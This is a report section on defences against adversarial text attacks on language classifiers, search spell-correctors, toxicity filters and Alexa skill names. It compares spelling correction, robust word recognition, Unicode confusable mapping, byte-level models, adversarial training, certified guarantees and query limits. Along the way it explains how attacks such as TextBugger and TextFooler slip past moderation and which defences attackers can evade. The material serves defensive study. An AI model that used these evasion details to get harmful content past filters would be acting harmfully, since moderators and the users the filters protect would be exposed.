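The Facebook arrest was unusual because the original text, the wrong translation and the police's decision all became public. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists it as an unintentional failure of a system already in use. Its entry draws on more than 20 news reports. News outlets would be unlikely to cover a misspelling that led to a delayed appointment or a small trading loss.

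## Defences and what they cost

Companies have good reason to deal with altered text before it reaches a model, because investigators can rarely trace a loss back to an altered spelling. The usual defences also change some text that nobody has tampered with, and these unwanted changes matter as much as the attacks the defences stop.

### A spelling checker in front of a classifier

Li and colleagues ran TextBugger's altered texts through a Microsoft spelling checker that takes the surrounding words into account, then sent the corrected versions to the commercial services. The table compares the attacks' success rates with and without this correction.

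| Service | Type of text | No correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | film reviews | 70.1% | 22.2% |
| IBM Watson | film reviews | 97.1% | 27.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | film reviews | 100.0% | 32.2% |
| Amazon AWS | film reviews | 100.0% | 20.8% |
| Google Perspective | online comments | 60.1% | 35.6% |
| IBM Classifier | online comments | 61.8% | 14.8% |

Spelling correction stopped at least two thirds of the successful attacks on film reviews, but well under half of those on Perspective. The checker fixed fewer than 40% of the swapped letters in the comments, possibly because many of the swaps were in swear words, which commercial checkers often avoid suggesting.

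The spell checker reversed less than 10% of the whole-word replacements because those words were spelled correctly. Li and colleagues note that attackers could respond by replacing more words and misspelling fewer. Their test seems to have used texts finished before the checker was in place, so an attacker who could test drafts against it would probably succeed more often than in this test.

### A recogniser that ignores the order of letters

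In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) put a small neural network in front of a classifier to work out each intended word. The network receives a word's first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between, so "dreadful" and "draedful" give it the same input. It also uses the neighbouring words, and it picks its answer from a list of 10,000 words.

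When no word on the list fits, the recogniser can leave the word unchanged, pass it to a second recogniser trained on more text, or replace it with the neutral word "a". The researchers tried all three options with BERT on short film reviews. Their attack tested every permitted one-letter change against the whole system until one changed the predicted label. For two-letter attacks, it kept the most damaging first change and searched for a second. The table gives the percentage of reviews classified correctly.

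| System | No attack | One letter | Two letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| With a free spelling corrector | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| With recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| With recogniser and second recogniser | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| With recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The version that substitutes "a" gave the best protection but was two points less accurate on unaltered reviews. Its accuracy stayed at 88.3% against attacks that only swapped inner letters, because those swaps didn't change its input.

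The version that replaces unrecognised words with "a" was the best defence, even though it got 10.6% of words wrong in a separate test, compared with 6.9% for the version with a second recogniser. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity, the number of different outputs an attacker can produce divided by the number of misspellings tried. Suppose an attacker tries 200 misspellings of "dreadful". The recogniser corrects 180, turns five into five other words and fails to recognise 15. If it passes those 15 on unchanged, the classifier receives 21 different inputs, a sensitivity of 10.5%. If it turns them into "a", the classifier receives only seven, a sensitivity of 3.5%, and the attacker has fewer chances to fool it.

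Substituting "a" could be a poor choice for moderation, though. Someone who wants to hide an insult has succeeded if the recogniser deletes it.

The recogniser also changes some correctly spelled names. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, this lowered accuracy without any attack from 89% to 84%. If the recogniser replaces two companies' names with "a", for example, sentences about different companies can become identical. Leaving unknown words unchanged avoided this loss of accuracy and still gave 84.5% under a one-letter attack. The test used only 200 pairs of sentences, so the five-point loss amounts to ten pairs.

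The attacks changed only the inner letters of words with at least four letters. The results therefore don't cover look-alike characters, invisible characters or synonyms.

### Correction in live search

A search engine has to correct spelling almost instantly. Google reported in 2021 that its spelling model, which had more than 680 million parameters, ran in under two milliseconds. Its older system tried letters near the typed ones on the keyboard until it reached a popular term. When Google announced the new model in 2020, it said the change improved spelling more than all its work over the previous five years, but it published no error rates that would let outsiders check this.

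The engine must also decide when to leave a query alone. At Bing's rate, 150 of every 1,000 queries contain a misspelling. A corrector that fixes 80% of those and wrongly changes 2% of the others would help 120 searchers and mislead 17. If its makers set a higher confidence threshold, it will wrongly change fewer queries but miss more misspellings. When Google replaces a query, it provides a link back to the original spelling so that searchers can undo a mistaken change.

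Search engines can mistake a rare name, such as a new company's, for a typing error. They make the opposite mistake with a linguistic-collision misspelling, which they leave uncorrected because it is a real word. More context helps in both cases, but a query that consists only of a name provides none.

Correction is also harder in languages with little text online. Search engines have traditionally learned common errors from users' reactions to suggested corrections, and there are few reactions to learn from in a language with few users. Bing had good correction for only about two dozen languages before Speller100 (The Next Web, 2021).

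Microsoft trained the new system on deliberately damaged web text, but in languages with no training data, this alone produced the right correction only about half the time. Microsoft then built about a dozen models for families of related languages, so that a model could apply what it learned from German to Luxembourgish.

Related languages can also mislead such a model. "Blood" is "Blut" in German and "Blutt" in Luxembourgish, and "finger" is "Finger" in German and "Fanger" in Luxembourgish. A corrector that relied too much on German would wrongly change both Luxembourgish words to the German spellings.

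Microsoft reports that people retyped their queries 5% less often with Speller100, and that clicks on its spelling suggestions rose from single digits to 67%. The second figure probably covers languages that had hardly any useful suggestions before, though Microsoft doesn't say. Neither figure shows how often Speller100 changed a correct word, or how well it works in any one language.

### Standard forms for characters

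Look-alike and invisible characters need a different remedy. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) describes ways to detect confusing text and includes a table that maps characters to others they resemble. The table has about 6,565 entries, including one that maps the Cyrillic "a" to the Latin one, according to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, a blog post by the programmer paultendo.

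A program can convert two words using a table of look-alike characters and compare the results. If "pan" with a Cyrillic "a" and ordinary "pan" both become "pan", a reader could confuse them. This method detects substitutions that a spelling checker may miss, and it needs no training data.

But converting all text permanently would cause new errors. The Russian word "сор", meaning "litter", consists of three Cyrillic letters that look like the Latin letters in "cop". If a search engine stored only the converted form, it would index Russian pages about litter under the same word as English pages about police officers. The documentation for a Perl implementation on MetaCPAN warns that the converted text isn't meant for display, storage or transmission.

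The table can cause errors within English too. It treats "m" as equivalent to "rn", since the two look alike in many typefaces, so "modem" and "modern" both become "rnodern". paultendo's *confusable detection without nfkc* describes a team that removed this rule to reduce false alarms.

A more careful system would convert only words that mix alphabets, such as "pan" with one Cyrillic letter. An attacker could evade this by writing "cop" entirely in Cyrillic letters, so the system would also need to check whether the rest of the text is in English.

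Deleting every invisible character is just as risky. In Persian, the word for "a letter" (the kind people post) and the word for "names of" can have the same six letters in the same order: n, a, m, h, a, y. The first has an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, after the fourth letter, and the second has it after the third. Readers can tell the words apart because the non-joiner changes which letters connect. If a program deletes the non-joiner, the two words become identical.

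Besides its uses in particular languages, the zero-width joiner builds combined emoji, according to UnicodeFYI's *The Unicode Odyssey · Chapter 8*. Without it, a family emoji can appear as separate people.

A rule that depends on context avoids much of this harm. For example, a program could keep the non-joiner between Persian letters and remove it between English ones. The Unicode Consortium included a section on limited contexts for joining characters in a 2023 draft of its standard. Boucher and colleagues found that Google Search handled the joiner and non-joiner well but not look-alike characters, so a company that protects against one kind of hidden change may not protect against others.

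### Models that read bytes

A company can use a model without a fixed set of tokens instead of repairing text. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes one that Jigsaw and Google built to score toxic comments. It takes in bytes, the units in which computers store characters. At each position, it combines blocks of one to four bytes, using a learned weight for each length. A misspelling still changes the input, but it can't split a word into completely different tokens.

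The researchers tested the byte model and several others on English comments in which they had randomly altered up to half of the letters, such as by changing "a" to "4" or "@" or deleting a vowel. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The byte model did better than the other models at every level of alteration, but all of them got worse as the share of altered letters rose.

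After further training on comments with 30% of the letters altered, the byte model recovered fully, to 86.0%. A token-based model reached 84.5%, about two points below its score on clean text. The extra training apparently used the same list of replacements as the test, so the result doesn't show that the byte model can handle replacements it has never seen.

On clean English comments, the larger byte model scored 97.7%, slightly below the 98.2% of a BERT model tailored to online comments. Across 12 languages, the byte model averaged 91.9% and the BERT model 84.0%, so the byte model's main advantage was in languages other than English.

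Reading bytes takes more computing, because "strawberry" is ten bytes but may be only one token. Lees and colleagues shortened the sequence inside the model to compensate. When Jigsaw launched the model in December 2021, half of requests took longer than about 200 milliseconds. The launch added ten languages, and English and the other existing languages kept their older models at that point. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses what Perspective's coming closure means for researchers who used it as a measuring tool.

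Pruthi and colleagues found that character-based models were easier to attack than word-based models. Changing one letter lowered their character model's accuracy from 70.3% to 32.6% and their word model's from 79.2% to 58.6%. The word model maps most misspellings to the same "unknown" entry, but the character model treats each one differently, which gives an attacker many more chances to cause an error.

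The two studies are compatible, because Lees and colleagues altered letters at random, while Pruthi and colleagues searched for the most damaging change. Perspective's model was also trained on billions of real online messages, whereas Pruthi and colleagues' character model was small. Reading text as bytes probably helps with ordinary errors and familiar respellings, but there is much less reason to rely on it against an attacker who can keep trying.

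### Training on altered text

Li and colleagues also added 2,000 of TextBugger's texts to the training data for three models of their own. The table shows the results for toxic comments.

| Model | Accuracy on clean text, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 88.5% → 86.7% | 92.3% → 27.6% |
| Convolutional network | 93.5% → 91.1% | 82.5% → 15.4% |
| Recurrent network | 90.7% → 92.3% | 94.8% → 11.0% |

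This defence loses about two points at most, but it may be less effective than its excellent results suggest. The "after" success rates are the share of existing altered texts that still fooled the retrained models, and nobody ran new attacks against those models.

Pruthi and colleagues found that training BERT on successful attacks raised its accuracy under a new one-letter attack only from 45.8% to 47.0%, while training on random errors lowered it to 41.0%. The models had learned to handle the altered words in their training data but not altered versions of other words. The studies used different models and attacks, which may explain some of the gap between their results, but a defence that fails when the attacker changes the spelling is of little use.

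Developers can also train a model to handle misspellings without writing out examples. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a method that alters the input in whatever way most increases the model's error, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. This requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a classifier can't do it.

The goal is more realistic for search rankers, because most misspelled queries aren't attacks. Zhuang and Zuccon improved their results in 2022 with a self-teaching method, which trains the ranker to give passages the same scores for a query with a typing error as for the same query without it. In the toy example, training would move the vector for "sydeny climate" from (0.2, 0.6) back towards (0.9, 0.4).

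General training doesn't seem to be a substitute for specific defences. Typing errors still reduced the accuracy of the instruction-trained models that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2025 and the Japanese reasoning model that Mibayashi and Ohshima tested in 2026.

### What a guarantee against word swaps covers

With all these tests, a stronger attack might find something the researchers missed. A mathematical guarantee removes this doubt for one text and one fixed list of replacements. The calculation is easy for the toy film-review classifier. For the review "clever plot, dreadful acting, boring", the list might allow "clever" to become "witty", "dreadful" to become "atrocious" and "boring" to become "tedious".

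| Word | Weight | Allowed replacement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| clever | +1.5 | witty | +1.7 |
| plot | +0.1 | none | |
| dreadful | −2.3 | atrocious | −1.2 |
| acting | +0.2 | none | |
| boring | −2.0 | tedious | −1.6 |

The attacker's best choice is the higher weight in each row, which gives 1.7 + 0.1 − 1.2 + 0.2 − 1.6 = −0.8. This is below zero, so none of the eight possible versions of the review scores as positive. Without "boring", the best choice would score +0.8, and the review would no longer be guaranteed to stay negative.

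A neural network doesn't simply add up weights, and there are far too many combinations of replacements to test separately. Six possible replacements for each of 20 words give 7²⁰ versions of a text, or about 80 quadrillion. Researchers instead calculate limits that the network's output can't exceed, or take its most common answer across many randomly altered copies and prove that no allowed swap could change that answer. The limits are often too loose, so a text may not get a guarantee even when no attack on it would work. Using many copies is also slower and can reduce accuracy on unattacked text, as combining altered copies did for Hauser and colleagues.

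A guarantee doesn't cover misspellings, invisible characters or synonyms missing from the list. It also doesn't show that the original label was right. If the list contains a false synonym, the model may have to give the same label to sentences with different meanings to qualify for the guarantee. Chiang and Lee found that automatically chosen synonyms often don't fit the sentence, which makes this a serious problem.

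### Checking skills before they open

Voice assistants need a way to tell two skills apart when their names sound the same. Amazon's rules forbid names that sound like existing ones, but in *SkillFence*, Hooda, Wallace and colleagues (2022) got approval for a skill called PhitBit, which sounds like the fitness service Fitbit. During one review, Alexa opened the real Fitbit skill instead, and Amazon told the researchers that theirs didn't work. On a later attempt, Alexa opened PhitBit and the skill passed. The researchers never published it, so no customer could open it by accident.

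Amazon could require each skill to have a unique name, but 7,656 skills shared a name with at least one other, and Amazon would have to decide which to remove. A strict rule also favours whoever registers a name first. Hooda and colleagues report that outside developers on Google's assistant had taken phrases close to the names of Lyft and Papa John's, which prevented those companies from using the phrases.

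SkillFence is a browser extension that uses the websites a person visits and the apps on their phone to work out which Alexa skills they want. If someone regularly uses Fitbit's website, SkillFence looks there for a link to the company's Alexa skill. It then enables that skill and disables those with similar names, because Alexa opens the enabled one when it has to choose between them.

In a test using data from 116 people, SkillFence protected 90.83% of the skills they needed from being confused with others. In live tests of the skills it had selected, the number of times Alexa opened the wrong skill fell from 17 to zero.

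SkillFence had a false acceptance rate of 19.83%. If the term has its usual meaning, SkillFence let through about one in five of the skills that the user didn't want. An unwanted skill isn't necessarily malicious, but it could still open when the user meant to use something else.

SkillFence also needs data on which websites people visit and which apps they have installed, and some users will find that more worrying than a speaker that opens the wrong skill. Alexa can't open a disabled skill, so anyone who wants a skill with a similar name has to enable it again first. Small developers without a website may get no protection.

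### Query limits, hidden scores and human review

A company can also make attacks harder without changing its model by limiting how many near-identical texts each account can submit. TextFooler averaged 1,134 queries per film review, so at a limit of 100 texts an hour, a typical attack would take more than 11 hours from one account. But TextBugger can work with far fewer queries, and attackers can open more accounts or prepare texts on their own models. The limit would also inconvenience a customer service department that sends thousands of similar messages for analysis.

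Hiding confidence scores removes the information TextBugger uses to rank words. Rounding them to one decimal place is weaker, since in the earlier example it would hide the small effect of removing "acting" but still reveal that "dreadful" matters. Hiding the scores also withholds them from legitimate users, such as a newspaper that wants to review every comment scoring above 0.3. And it does little against people like the Instagram users who learned by watching which posts disappeared.

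Human reviewers can usually read a misspelled insult, and invisible characters don't change what they see, but reviewing takes a lot of time. If a site gets 100,000 comments a day and sends 5% of them to moderators who spend 20 seconds on each, it needs nearly 28 hours of work a day. Baidu's scam detector kept the workload manageable by automatically discarding almost all pages before staff checked the rest.

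Moderators also can't correct the filter's mistakes on comments they never see. A successfully disguised insult may score 0.05 and go straight onto the site. To measure how often this happens, the site could have moderators read a random sample of the comments its filter approved. Checking 500 a day would add less than three hours of work and would also show whether a new spelling had started to get through.
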